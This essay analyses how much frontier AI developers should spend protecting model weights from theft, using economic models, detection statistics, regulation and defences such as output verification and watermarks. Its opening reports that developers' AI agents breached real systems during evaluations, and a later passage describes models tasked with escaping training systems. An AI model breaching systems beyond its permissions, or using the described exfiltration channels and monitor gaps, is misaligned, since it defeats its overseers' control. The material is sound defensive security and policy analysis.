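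Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. On 31 August, Anthropic announced it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The two companies took these measures because of their own AI agents' conduct and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming OpenAI model, might be dangerously good at hacking, not because of a theft of weights. Some of the changes should also hinder thieves. Separating networks and removing permanent privileges makes it harder for an intruder in one system to reach others. OpenAI's new monitoring is less relevant to theft, because it tracks what models do and would probably miss a person using a stolen staff account.

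August's events support the adaptive view on speed, but they also suggest that reacting is expensive. OpenAI said that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it monitors (inference is the running of a trained model). At that rate, monitoring $100 million worth of inference would cost another $20 million. Some of this spending would have been necessary anyway, but a developer that had isolated its test systems earlier might have avoided at least some of the pauses.

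### When the first attack takes the weights

A developer can learn from an attack only if it notices the attack and survives the loss. Böhme and Moore's model assumes both, since the defender always sees which route the attacker used and would keep half its earnings even if it were attacked in every round. But if a thief copies the weights unnoticed even once, the developer permanently loses exclusive control of the model and does not know that it has a weak point to fix.

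A year without a visible attack may mislead an adaptive developer. It will tend to conclude that its security is adequate, and may move money elsewhere, even though a state could have copied the weights without being detected. If that had happened, the developer's next model would have the same weakness, and the thief would already know how to exploit it.

The three-route example shows how little room for error there is. If the first attack takes the weights, and the developer finds out and protects the route for its next model, adaptive defence costs $10.09 billion. Now let *q* be the chance that the first attack succeeds in taking the weights. The expected cost of adaptive defence, in millions of dollars, is:

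90 + 25 × (1 − *q*) + 10,000 × *q* = 115 + 9,975 × *q*

Fixed defence costs 270, so the two strategies cost the same when *q* is 155 ÷ 9,975, or about 1.6 per cent. The developer should wait only if it is confident of stopping more than 98 per cent of first attacks before the weights leave. If the chance of any attack is only 50 per cent, the limit on *q* rises to 4.3 per cent, and the developer still has to stop more than 95 per cent of first attacks.

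The calculation favours fixed defence because it assumes that protections close a route completely, which real ones do not. If the three purchases only made theft less likely, the developer could tolerate a higher *q*. Even so, a developer with good logs and monitoring might have a low enough *q* against a criminal gang, but nobody has shown that any company has one against a leading intelligence service. The adaptive view therefore depends heavily on how well developers can find a hidden foothold.

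Böhme and Moore considered only the defender's private costs, not losses to the public. They noted that governments might need to step in where low spending harms others. The theft of a model that helps people make weapons is plainly such a case.

### Learning without a theft

Supporters of adaptive defence can reply that an attack is only one way to find a weak point. Near misses, testing and capability thresholds can all show the need for more security while the weights are still safe.

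The Hugging Face incident was a near miss of this kind. OpenAI's models found holes in the company's isolation that a thief might also have found, and OpenAI could close them without losing a model. But it learned only about the routes its own agents took, and a patient intelligence service might choose others. Developers also learn of near misses by luck, as Anthropic did through an outside tip about its contractors.

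A defender can pay for testing to find its weakest link, which is more systematic than waiting for an attacker to find it. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to the engineering work a company does before deploying a system. In the extended model, this work makes the defender less uncertain about its vulnerabilities and raises the attacker's costs.

Suppose the developer in the example hires testers for $30 million, and they have an 80 per cent chance of identifying the weak route. If they succeed, the developer protects only that route, for $90 million. If they find nothing, it protects all three, for $270 million. The expected cost is $30 million + 0.8 × $90 million + 0.2 × $270 million, or $156 million. That is $114 million less than fixed defence, and the developer doesn't have to suffer an intrusion first.

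The saving is small compared with what is at stake. The expected loss would cancel it out if there were also a 1.1 per cent chance that the testers had missed a second weak route and a thief used it to take the weights. Testers may lack the skill to find weaknesses that a leading state could exploit. Brianna Rosen wants the government to help, arguing that developers would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, Free Press Journal reports.

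AI models may narrow the gap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had teams of its strongest models continuously trying to escape its training systems and reach the internet. Such tests improve with each new model, but they are best suited to finding software flaws and will not reveal whether an employee would take a bribe.

A developer can act on capability thresholds before anyone attacks, but they are useful only if they give enough notice. Anthropic once required its tests to leave a sixfold margin of scale between current models and a dangerous one, which would have given it time to prepare. It dropped the requirement in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to predict such a margin with confidence. In the same review, it admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability,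 though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and said that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how short the notice can be. The company determined on 7 August 2026 that the model might have reached the Critical level in hacking, and confirmed it 25 days later, on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. A developer that began work on SL3 at the first sign and met the shortest of RAND's estimates would have finished about five months after the confirmation.

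Such a developer could keep the model from customers and pause research on it in the meantime. Neither step would protect the weights, which a thief can copy as soon as they exist. A threshold that depends on testing a finished model therefore comes too late for any protection that takes a long time to put in place. The developer has to set the threshold low enough for an earlier, weaker model to cross it, and accept that it will sometimes pay for security that the next model does not need.

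## The case for spending in proportion to expected loss

A dollar spent on guarding weights cannot also buy compute, pay researchers or fund safety testing. Supporters of proportionate spending conclude that a developer should add protection only as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. The rule does not determine when to buy protection, so a developer can follow it whether it builds defenses early or waits. The developer has to count the full cost of protection, including security overhead and delay.

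The rule limits overspending. Almost any security measure makes theft a little harder, so a developer could otherwise keep adding measures indefinitely. But the rule can also justify a very large budget. If another $50 million would prevent $200 million of expected loss, the developer should spend it, regardless of how much it has already spent.

### The Gordon and Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out where a company should stop. Their model describes a company that already has some security and is considering more. It uses four quantities:

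- *L* is the loss from a theft, multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one.
- *v* is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the company adds nothing.
- *z* is the amount the company adds to its security spending.
- α measures how effective that spending is.

In the simplest version, spending *z* reduces the chance of a successful theft from *v* to *v*/(α*z* + 1). Each dollar helps less than the one before it, as one would expect if the company buys the best measures first. The net benefit is the reduction in expected loss minus the cost:

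*vL* − *vL*/(α*z* + 1) − *z*

At any level of spending, one more dollar prevents α*vL*/(α*z* + 1)² dollars of expected loss. The company should stop when this equals 1, which happens when α*z* + 1 is the square root of α*vL*. The best budget is therefore:

*z** = (√(α*vL*) − 1)/α

If α*vL* is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents no more than a dollar of loss, and the best budget is zero.

As an illustration, suppose a thief is certain to try to steal the hypothetical developer's model and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding against its present security. The theft would cost $10 billion, so the expected loss is $2 billion. Suppose also that α is 0.01 per $1 million, so the first $100 million of extra spending halves the chance of theft. In millions of dollars, α*vL* is 0.01 × 0.2 × 10,000, or 20. Its square root is 4.47, so the best budget for extra security is (4.47 − 1) ÷ 0.01, or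 about $347 million. That leaves a 4.5 per cent chance of theft.

| Extra spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Loss prevented by the last $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $2,000 million | – |
| $100 million | 10% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| $200 million | 6.7% | $667 million | $333 million |
| $300 million | 5% | $500 million | $167 million |
| $400 million | 4% | $400 million | $100 million |
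| $500 million | 3.3% | $333 million | $67 million |

The fourth $100 million breaks even overall, but its first $47 million prevents more expected loss than it costs and the rest prevents less. Stopping at $347 million leaves a 4.5 per cent chance of losing a $10 billion model. Reducing that chance to 3.5 per cent would cost another $124 million and prevent only $97 million of expected loss.

The result is sensitive to α, which nobody knows for any frontier developer:

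| Spending that halves the chance of theft | Best budget | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $131 million | 1.4% |
| $100 million | $347 million | 4.5% |
| $500 million | $500 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | $414 million | 14.1% |
| $2 billion or more | None | 20% |

The budget is largest when security measures are moderately effective. If they are very effective, the developer needs to spend little to get enough protection, and if they are very ineffective, it shouldn't spend money on them. The RAND experts who thought a determined top state couldn't be stopped would put the developer in the last row against such an attacker, though it would still need a budget for protection against criminals.

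Gordon and Loeb also considered a curve on which the chance of theft falls to *v* raised to the power α*z* + 1. With the same figures, the best budget is $216 million and the remaining chance of theft is 0.6 per cent. On this curve a badly exposed secret is extremely expensive to protect, so a company may do better to concentrate on moderately exposed ones. In one illustration, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if *v* is between about 10 and 70 per cent. Their example of a badly exposed secret is the planned sale of a business unit, which so many people could leak that watching them all would cost too much. Research ideas at an AI company may be just as hard to protect, since any researcher can repeat one in a sentence.

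### The 37 per cent ceiling

The $347 million budget is 17 per cent of the $2 billion expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for both types of curve, the best budget never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss (1/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718).

For the curve in the example, the best budget as a share of expected loss is (√*x* − 1)/*x*, where *x* is α*vL*. This share is largest when *x* is 4, where it equals one quarter, so a developer that believed in this curve should never spend more than a quarter of its expected loss. In the general form of the curve, the divisor α*z* + 1 is raised to a power β of at least 1, and the largest possible share is (β/(β + 1)) raised to the power β + 1. This maximum is 25 per cent when β is 1 and 30 per cent when β is 2, and it approaches 37 per cent as β grows.

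Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applied to every reasonable curve, and others soon showed that it does not. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues review the exceptions in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (2021). Kjell Hausken found some of the first by considering security that does little at low levels of spending, becomes much more effective as spending grows, and then runs into diminishing returns. In such cases the best budget can jump from nothing to a large sum, and it can exceed 37 per cent of the expected loss.

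Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found exceptions even when returns diminish from the first dollar. Willemson assumed that some finite sum would remove the threat completely. The best budget could then reach almost 50 per cent of the expected loss under all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, and could approach 100 per cent if one technical condition about the smoothness of the curve were relaxed.

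At that extreme the curve is almost a straight line, so the last dollar prevents nearly as much expected loss as the first. Suppose the developer could remove its 20 per cent risk for $1.9 billion, with each dollar reducing the risk by the same amount. Each dollar would prevent about $1.05 of expected loss, so the developer should spend the full $1.9 billion.

There is little evidence about which curve is realistic. Willemson's *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* discusses a Japanese study of email viruses that favoured Gordon and Loeb's second curve, but the study compared it only with their first. Evidence is even scarcer for model weights, because there are no confirmed state thefts to fit a curve to. So the 37 per cent figure is best treated as a mathematical result of two convenient equations.

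### Protection that works only when it is complete

Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can buy security in small amounts and that every amount helps. They acknowledge that companies actually buy security in larger, discrete amounts, and that the ceiling applies only if there are no new fixed costs.

High-end protection for weights may badly violate this assumption. If a state can use any of several routes and chooses the easiest, closing all but one of them leaves its chance of success almost unchanged. Suppose that closing every route costs the developer $1.5 billion and cuts the chance of theft from 20 to 2 per cent, while spending less achieves nothing. Closing every route prevents 0.18 × $10 billion, or $1.8 billion, of expected loss, so the developer should do it even though it costs 75 per cent of the original $2 billion expected loss. If the developer applied the 37 per cent rule,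 it would stop at $736 million and still face a 20 per cent chance of theft.

The same reasoning can justify spending nothing. If the package cost $1.9 billion, the developer would be better off without it, and a partial version would be worse than either the full package or nothing.

Attackers do not always know which route is easiest, and closing one route stops any thief who could use only that one. A smooth curve is therefore a fair approximation for criminals, who vary widely in skill and mostly rely on ordinary methods. It is much less plausible for a leading state that can use all 38 of RAND's attack vectors. A developer could use the formula to set its budget for defending against criminals and decide separately whether to pay for SL5.

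### Lasting equipment and ruinous losses

The original model covers a single period, as if the company used up all its security within the year. Krutilla and colleagues extend the model to security that lasts longer. The yearly cost of a dollar's worth of security is then the return the company could have earned elsewhere plus the value the security loses as it ages. If these are 10 and 30 per cent, each dollar of security costs 40 cents a year.

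If the hypothetical developer faces the same risk every year, its best stock of security is worth $607 million, which lowers the chance of theft to 2.8 per cent a year. Replacing what wears out costs $182 million a year, about half the annual spending under the single-period model. The saving depends on how quickly the security ages. Walls and vetting departments last for years, but a defence tied to one generation of chips may not. If a measure becomes useless within a year, the single-period model is close to correct.

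Gordon and Loeb also assume that the company cares only about average results. They therefore exclude catastrophic losses, since a company facing ruin will reasonably pay more than its expected loss to avoid it. Losing $10 billion could bankrupt a small developer, which should then spend more than the formula suggests. Gordon and Loeb also exclude national assets, which makes the model harder to apply to frontier weights, because much of the concern about state theft rests on the idea that the weights are becoming national assets.

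### Losses that fall on others

So far the calculation counts only what the developer would lose. Suppose that a thief's use of the model would cost society $100 billion, including the developer's own $10 billion. The formula gives a very different budget:

| | Developer's own loss | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss with no extra spending | $2 billion | $20 billion |
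| Best budget | $347 million | $1,314 million |
| Remaining chance of theft | 4.5% | 1.4% |

The loss to society is ten times the developer's own loss, but the best budget for society is less than four times as large as the best budget for the developer, because spending has diminishing returns. The larger budget costs $967 million more and prevents about $3.1 billion more in expected loss to society, but only $306 million of that would have fallen on the developer. A developer that spent the extra money voluntarily would be $661 million worse off.

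Krutilla and colleagues describe a 2015 extension of the model by Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors. In this version, once the harm to others is more than 1.72 times the company's own loss, the ceiling on the best budget for society is higher than the company's entire expected loss. In the example, the harm to others is nine times the developer's loss, but the best budget is about two-thirds of the developer's $2 billion expected loss, well below that ceiling.

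An externality is a harm that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warned that externalities may lead even rational companies to spend too little on cybersecurity. Nevo applies the argument to sabotage of AI systems. If a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a system for use in wartime, the developer's profits do not suffer in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to look for the weakness. A state that quietly copied a model for its own intelligence service would create much the same problem.

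Competition widens the gap. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if the other leading companies do not follow. If the extra $967 million also slowed the developer enough to lose it $500 million in sales to a less careful competitor, acting alone would cost it almost $1.5 billion. If every developer had to take the same measures, this developer would have no reason to expect to lose those sales.

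Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research and once worked on security at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He thought companies' own incentives might get them to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he said his estimate was not well calibrated. For a company spending $12 billion a year, that would be $4 billion, which is twice the expected private loss in the example but a fifth of the loss to society.

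### Public funding and mandates

A government could close the gap by paying for security, requiring it, or making developers liable for the harm that a theft causes.

Nevo prefers to start with public money. He wants the government to pay for transferring its anti-tamper technology to chip makers, and for mathematical methods of verifying software that don't require companies to have specialist staff. He would have the government own the full-scale SL5 data centres and run them in partnership with industry, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. The government could later require companies to adopt the resulting tools, pay them to do so, or let them choose.

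Public money makes the most sense for research, because every developer can use the results. It is harder to justify for measures that a profitable company would have bought anyway. In the example, a government should aim to pay for some of the extra $967 million without replacing the first $347 million, but only the developer knows how much it would have spent on its own.

Ladish thinks governments also have to be involved for practical reasons, because they have the best attackers to test a developer's defences and more power to screen staff and guard buildings. But he doubts they can defend systems on their own. Chinese hackers stole 22 million security-clearance records from the US government, and most of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies. He favours a partnership, with checks to prevent the government from gaining sole control of the technology.

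A mandate costs taxpayers less but requires a regulator to choose how much developers must spend. If the theft of a smaller developer's model would cost society $1 billion instead of $100 billion, the best budget would be $41 million, and requiring that developer to spend $1.3 billion would be very wasteful. The regulator would therefore have to vary the requirement with the harm a stolen model could do, which it could estimate only roughly.

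*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a theoretical model published by the Bank of Canada, offers some support for both mandates and liability. Companies in the model spend too little because clients cannot see how much security those companies have bought. A minimum standard corrects this, and so does a law that moves the cost of attacks from clients to companies.

Clients and the public cannot see much of frontier developers' security either, but liability would work less well for stolen weights. The people harmed by a stolen model may have no connection with the developer and no way to trace the harm back to it. A developer also cannot pay $100 billion in damages if its assets are worth less than that. A minimum standard avoids both problems if someone inspects the developer before a theft.

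### What the EU and California require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. A company that signs the safety and security chapter has to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and then put suitable protections in place, such as access controls and encryption for unreleased weights. The code exempts models less capable than one anybody can already download. This exemption is consistent with spending in proportion to expected loss, because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

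California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. They must also report a theft of weights to the state if it results in death or injury. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

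Neither text sets a minimum budget, and both leave developers much of the decision about how far to defend against state attackers. California's law requires a company to describe its security and do what it describes, which makes it harder to cut spending quietly. But a company could comply fully with a framework based on the $10 billion it would itself lose. The maximum penalty is also far smaller than the $967 million in the example, so any pressure to spend more would come mainly from publicity, customers or investors.

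### The cost to research

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, takes seriously the view that protecting AI systems from states would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He thinks security overhead hurts a company more than the money it spends on security purchases. Dividing up information leaves fewer people looking at each research problem, and irritated researchers can leave for a competitor.

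He also points out that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. At the extreme, he says, strict security could destroy the advantage it was supposed to protect. A security measure that slowed a company by 50 per cent would be untenable, because at half speed a company with a three-month lead would lose it in six months.

The developer can account for this by counting lost research as part of *z*. Suppose every dollar of purchases also causes a dollar's worth of lost research. Halving the chance of theft then costs $200 million in total. The best budget rises to $432 million, half of it lost research, but leaves a 6.3 per cent chance of theft instead of 4.5 per cent. Large research losses therefore justify accepting more risk, though in this case they don't justify giving up on protection.

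Brundage responds that companies can reduce and share these costs. For example, single sign-on, which lets an employee use one login for many systems, made companies more secure and saved their staff trouble. He wants governments and philanthropists to fund two technologies that many developers could use. The first is chips that keep weights encrypted while a model runs, at the scale that commercial models need. The second is well-documented software that lets employees query and adjust models without being able to copy them. He thinks weights are a better target for strict protection than research ideas, because nearly all research can be done without direct access to the weights. He would apply the strictest measures only to the few models that need them.

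Suppose shared research made security twice as effective, so that $50 million halved the chance of theft in the original example. The developer's best budget would fall from $347 million to $266 million, and the remaining chance of theft would fall from 4.5 to 3.2 per cent. Lower spending and lower expected loss would together save the developer $212 million. If the research cost $500 million, one developer would not fund it alone, but three such developers would gain $636 million in total, so they could fund it jointly, or a government could pay for it and recover the cost from them.

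Sharing costs does not remove the need for a mandate or subsidy. Even with the better tools, the developer would still choose to spend far less than $950 million, the best budget for society. Shared tools also carry a risk, since a flaw in one could expose every company that uses it.

### Whether secure weights encourage racing

A different objection is that protecting weights could make AI development more dangerous by raising the reward for being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. Peter Jordan argues in *Hot Take*, a short forum post, that companies and states would have little to gain from paying to train a model if anyone could steal it, whereas the first to build AGI could dominate everyone else if theft were impossible. By this reasoning, each improvement in security gives states and companies more reason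 to hurry and possibly to neglect safety.

The size of this effect depends on how likely theft already was. Suppose that being first is worth $100 billion, and that the advantage disappears if a rival steals the model. With a 20 per cent chance of theft, the expected advantage is $80 billion. The developer's $347 million budget raises it by 19 per cent, to $95.5 billion, and the larger budget that is best for society adds only another 3 per cent. But if a leading state had a 90 per cent chance of stealing the model and SL5 cut that to 10 per cent, the expected advantage would rise from $10 billion to $90 billion. The objection is therefore strongest against SL5 and very weak against SL3, which protects against criminals who are not competing to build AGI.

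Jordan himself raises a problem with the argument. If weak security discouraged investment, nobody should have been willing to fund AGI under existing conditions, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in a single funding round. Investors may underestimate the chance of theft, or they may expect to profit from selling access to a model even if a foreign government has a copy. Either way, poor security has not done much to restrain the race so far. He also says he left misuse out of the argument, and that anyone mainly worried about misuse has a much stronger reason to want better security.

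Ladish's talk suggests another reply. Many plans for developing advanced AI safely depend on the developer being cautious, and a state or company under enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to be as careful. It might remove the model's safeguards or go on to build a larger version. Ladish's research group had stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. If thieves tend to be less careful than the developers they steal from, weak security adds reckless competitors to the race, even if it makes winning less valuable.

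## Whether slow or postponed theft can be detected

Adaptive defence works only if the developer notices an intruder in time. In the three-route example, the developer had to stop more than 98 per cent of first attacks before the weights left. Supporters of building defences years ahead doubt that any company can do this against a state. Supporters of adaptive defence can reply that moving several terabytes unnoticed is very hard.

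The reply is convincing for quick thefts, but a thief can also work slowly or wait. In a staged theft, the thief copies the weights in small parts over days or months. In a delayed theft, the thief keeps hidden access to the developer's systems and waits for a more valuable model. The thief can also copy encrypted files now and store them until it can decrypt them.

### How long a staged theft takes

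A limit on outbound data sets a minimum duration for a staged theft, equal to the size of the files divided by the limit. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and no more than 100 gigabytes can leave each day, the thief needs at least 20 days (2,000 ÷ 100).

Suppose the developer has a fixed chance *p* of catching the thief each day. The thief then goes undetected for *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in its model of weight theft. If *p* is 5 per cent and the theft takes 20 days, the thief escapes notice with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. Halving the outbound limit doubles the time to 40 days and cuts that probability to 13 per cent. Keeping the original limit but raising *p* to 20 per cent cuts it to 1 per cent.

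| Outbound limit per day | Minimum duration | Escape at 1% daily detection | Escape at 5% | Escape at 20% | Daily detection needed to stop 98.4% of thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 20 days | 82% | 36% | 1% | 19% |
| 50 GB | 40 days | 67% | 13% | Under 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 GB | 200 days | 13% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 2% |

The last column uses the break-even point from the three-route example. A developer with a 100-gigabyte limit would need a 19 per cent daily chance of catching the thief before it could safely wait, but one that could operate with a 10-gigabyte limit would need only 2 per cent.

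A developer can use these chances to set a budget. Suppose that theft would cost the developer $10 billion and that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that a thief gets as far as copying the files. With a 36 per cent chance of escape, the expected loss is about $72 million a year. Halving the limit would cut this by $46 million, and raising detection to 20 per cent instead would cut it by $69 million.

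In tests on small models, published in January 2026, Brown and colleagues also found that thieves could shrink the files far more than developers had assumed, so an outbound limit needs a wide margin. A thief who had to move only a quarter as much data would need 5 days instead of 20, and with a 5 per cent chance of detection each day, the chance of escaping detection would rise from 36 to 77 per cent. The limit also has to apply to the combined outbound traffic of all the systems that hold the weights. If ten servers each had a daily allowance of 100 gigabytes, a thief with access to all ten could finish in two days.

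A limit this low may suit the systems where a developer trains or stores its models, but it would not work for a large public service. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text, or about 30 kilobytes, a day. At that rate, 100 million users would receive 3 terabytes a day, more than the size of the whole model in the example. If each user also received one image a day, the total would be about 150 terabytes.

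Lowering the limit may also achieve less than the table suggests. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out any increase in the risk of detection when the thief is more active. Suppose that a thief who moves half as much each day is half as likely to be caught. At 50 gigabytes a day and a 2.5 per cent daily chance of detection, the theft takes 40 days and succeeds 36 per cent of the time, the same as before. A lower limit helps only to the extent that the developer can detect the intruder's presence, for instance through an unusual login or an altered program, and not just the volume of data being moved, so it is a poor substitute for monitoring the systems themselves.

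### How likely detection is

The 5 per cent in the example is an assumption, and nobody has published a measured figure for a frontier developer. Brown and colleagues assume 0.1 per cent a day because they expect thieves to keep their activity low, and they call the number "highly situational". At that rate, a 20-day theft would succeed 98 per cent of the time.

Records of ordinary hacking suggest something in between. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, searched a public database of security incidents and found 150 cases of hacking or malicious software in which the victim had given an exact time to discovery. Discovery took 198 days on average. Victims discovered 23 per cent of the intrusions within 20 days, equivalent to a daily chance of 1.3 per cent, and 33 per cent within 60 days, equivalent to 0.7 per cent a day. The daily chance fell over time, presumably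 because victims caught the careless intruders early. A fixed *p* is therefore likely to exaggerate the chance of catching a thief who has already gone unnoticed for months.

The data end in 2016, and frontier developers probably watch their systems more closely than the average victim did. But the database contains only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, so it makes detection look easier than it is.

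A developer could measure its own detection rate by paying testers to copy dummy files. It is much harder to show that detection is strong enough for adaptive defence than to show that it is too weak. Five tests would have an 89 per cent chance of exposing a system that lets 36 per cent of thefts through. But to be 95 per cent confident that a system stops at least 98.4 per cent of thefts, the developer would have to catch about 190 test thefts in a row. If each lasted 20 days and the testers ran them one after another, this would take more than ten years. They could run many at once, but staff would soon learn to expect them.

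The theft of trade secrets by Google engineer Linwei Ding shows how long an insider can keep stealing material in stages. According to US prosecutors, Ding copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. Google uncovered the copying only around the end of 2023, after he had resigned. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

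The copying went on for about 11 months. If Google had had a 5 per cent chance of noticing it each day, the chance of it going unnoticed for that long would have been about 1 in 40 million. At 0.2 per cent a day, the employee would still have had only about a 50 per cent chance of finishing undetected. One case cannot establish a general rate, but it suggests that a 5 per cent daily chance of detection is optimistic when an employee is allowed to open the files he copies.

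Ding's documents were also tiny compared with model weights. A limit on outbound data that would delay the theft of a model by weeks would not hinder someone taking a few thousand pages. A developer that wants to protect its research ideas has to pay for other measures, such as restricting who can read them.

### Checking a model's answers

A service that sends out terabytes every day has to check what it is sending, because an intruder who controlled the server running the model might try to smuggle the weights out in the model's answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that limits how much could leave this way. One of the researchers works at Anthropic.

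A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. If an uncompromised server receives the same question and seed again, it should produce almost the same answer. In the proposed system, the developer logs every question, answer and seed. A separate, isolated computer then re-runs a random sample and looks for tokens that the model should not have produced.

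The match is never perfect, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens could have come out in more than one way without any tampering. Stolen data would have to fit within that variation, or the check would flag it.

Researchers tested the check on four openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations. They calculated the most information a thief could fit into answers the check would accept, whatever method the thief used. For the largest model, this was less than 0.5 per cent of what the answers could otherwise carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

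For the service with 100 million users, a thief who could fill all 3 terabytes of daily traffic would have the 2-terabyte model in 16 hours. With the check, the thief could move at most 15 gigabytes a day and would need 133 days. If the chance of detection were 1.3 per cent a day, the thief's chance of avoiding it throughout would fall from 99 to about 17 per cent. Both durations are worst cases, because most answers go to genuine customers rather than the thief.

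Checking takes fairly little compute, because reading through a finished answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, and the developer needs to check only a sample. The system also catches bugs, so a developer has a reason to install it even if it doubts that anyone will attack.

However, the guarantee covers only one route. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the intruder has no other way to signal to the outside and cannot alter the logs, predict which answers the developer will check, or compromise the computer that checks them. They do not try to stop someone from carrying off a disk or copying the weights through an employee's laptop. They tested text from models much smaller than today's best, and leave open how well the limit holds against prompts designed to make a model's answers less predictable.

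False alarms could also be a problem. The paper gives their rate as below 1 per cent in one place and as 0.01 per cent in another. If the developer checked a billion tokens, the first rate would mean up to 10 million false alarms and the second 100,000. The developer would have to group the results by user, server or period before staff could investigate them, and the grouping it used would affect which thefts it caught.

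### Marking the weights

A forensic watermark is a mark hidden in the weights. It can help the developer recognise a stolen copy and work out where it came from, but it cannot prevent the theft. Brown and colleagues found it the most promising of the three defences they tested. They also tested regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces copied at different times would not fit together, but showed that an attacker could undo this.

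Their watermark held 128 bits, enough to record when and on which server the developer had made that copy. Adding it to one layer of a model took a tenth of a second. The team then trained the model further, as a thief might to adapt it, and could still read the mark without errors. They did not test whether the mark would survive an attempt to remove it.

In the three-route example, a developer that could use a watermark to trace a stolen copy to one route would spend $90 million on protecting its next model instead of $270 million. But it can read the watermark only if it obtains the stolen files. That might happen if a criminal published the model or a competitor's copy came up in court, but not if an intelligence service kept the model to itself. If the developer recovered a copy after one theft in ten, the watermark would save it an average of $18 million per theft, far more than the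 watermark is likely to cost.

### Leaving time to respond

Noticing a theft is useful only if the developer can then stop it. Security specialists say that protection time must be longer than detection time plus response time. Protection time is how long the attacker needs to succeed, detection time is how long the defender takes to notice, and response time is how long it then takes to make the system safe. Farhang and Grossklags credit the idea to Winn Schwartau, who introduced it in 1999.

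Farhang and Grossklags illustrate slow response with a hijacking. In February 2014, an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot hijacked his own flight and told ground controllers, so they detected it immediately. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss escort because the Swiss Air Force did not start work until 8 a.m.

In the example with a 100-gigabyte limit, protection time is 20 days. If the developer needs a week to confirm an alarm and cut the thief off, it has to notice the theft within the first 13 days. With a 5 per cent chance of detection each day, the week's delay raises the thief's chance of success from 36 to 51 per cent. A two-day response would lower it to 40 per cent. The developer could also have its systems block outbound traffic automatically, but every false alarm would then interrupt its service.

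For most companies, detection takes much longer than response. Anthropic, for example, took far longer to learn of its contractors' misuse than to cut them off. Farhang and Grossklags found only four incidents with exact times for both when the data was removed and when the victim discovered it. In all four, the data was gone before the victim noticed.

The rule also explains why a developer needs different protections against thefts of different speeds. Rinberg and colleagues describe a fast theft as one that finishes before people can intervene, so only limits and automatic blocks help. A theft lasting days or weeks gives an incident-response team time to act. A theft lasting months or years may give the thief a model that is already out of date. A measure that slows a thief can therefore be worth buying even if the developer never detects the theft.

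### Removing hidden intruders

A developer can also reset its systems without knowing whether anyone has broken in, for instance by changing passwords and rebuilding servers from clean copies. Each reset may cut off an intruder's access, but it costs money and disrupts work.

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource such as a server. Either player can move at any time to take control, but neither knows who has it until they move. Each player's score is the share of time they hold the resource minus the cost of their moves.

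Consider a game in which a developer and an attacker compete for control of a resource, and the developer regains control by resetting it. If both move at fixed intervals and their moves cost the same, each controls the resource half the time and spends as much as it gains. If one has higher costs, that player's net gain is zero. Cheap resets therefore give the developer a large advantage, and a developer that can reset often enough may persuade the attacker to give up.

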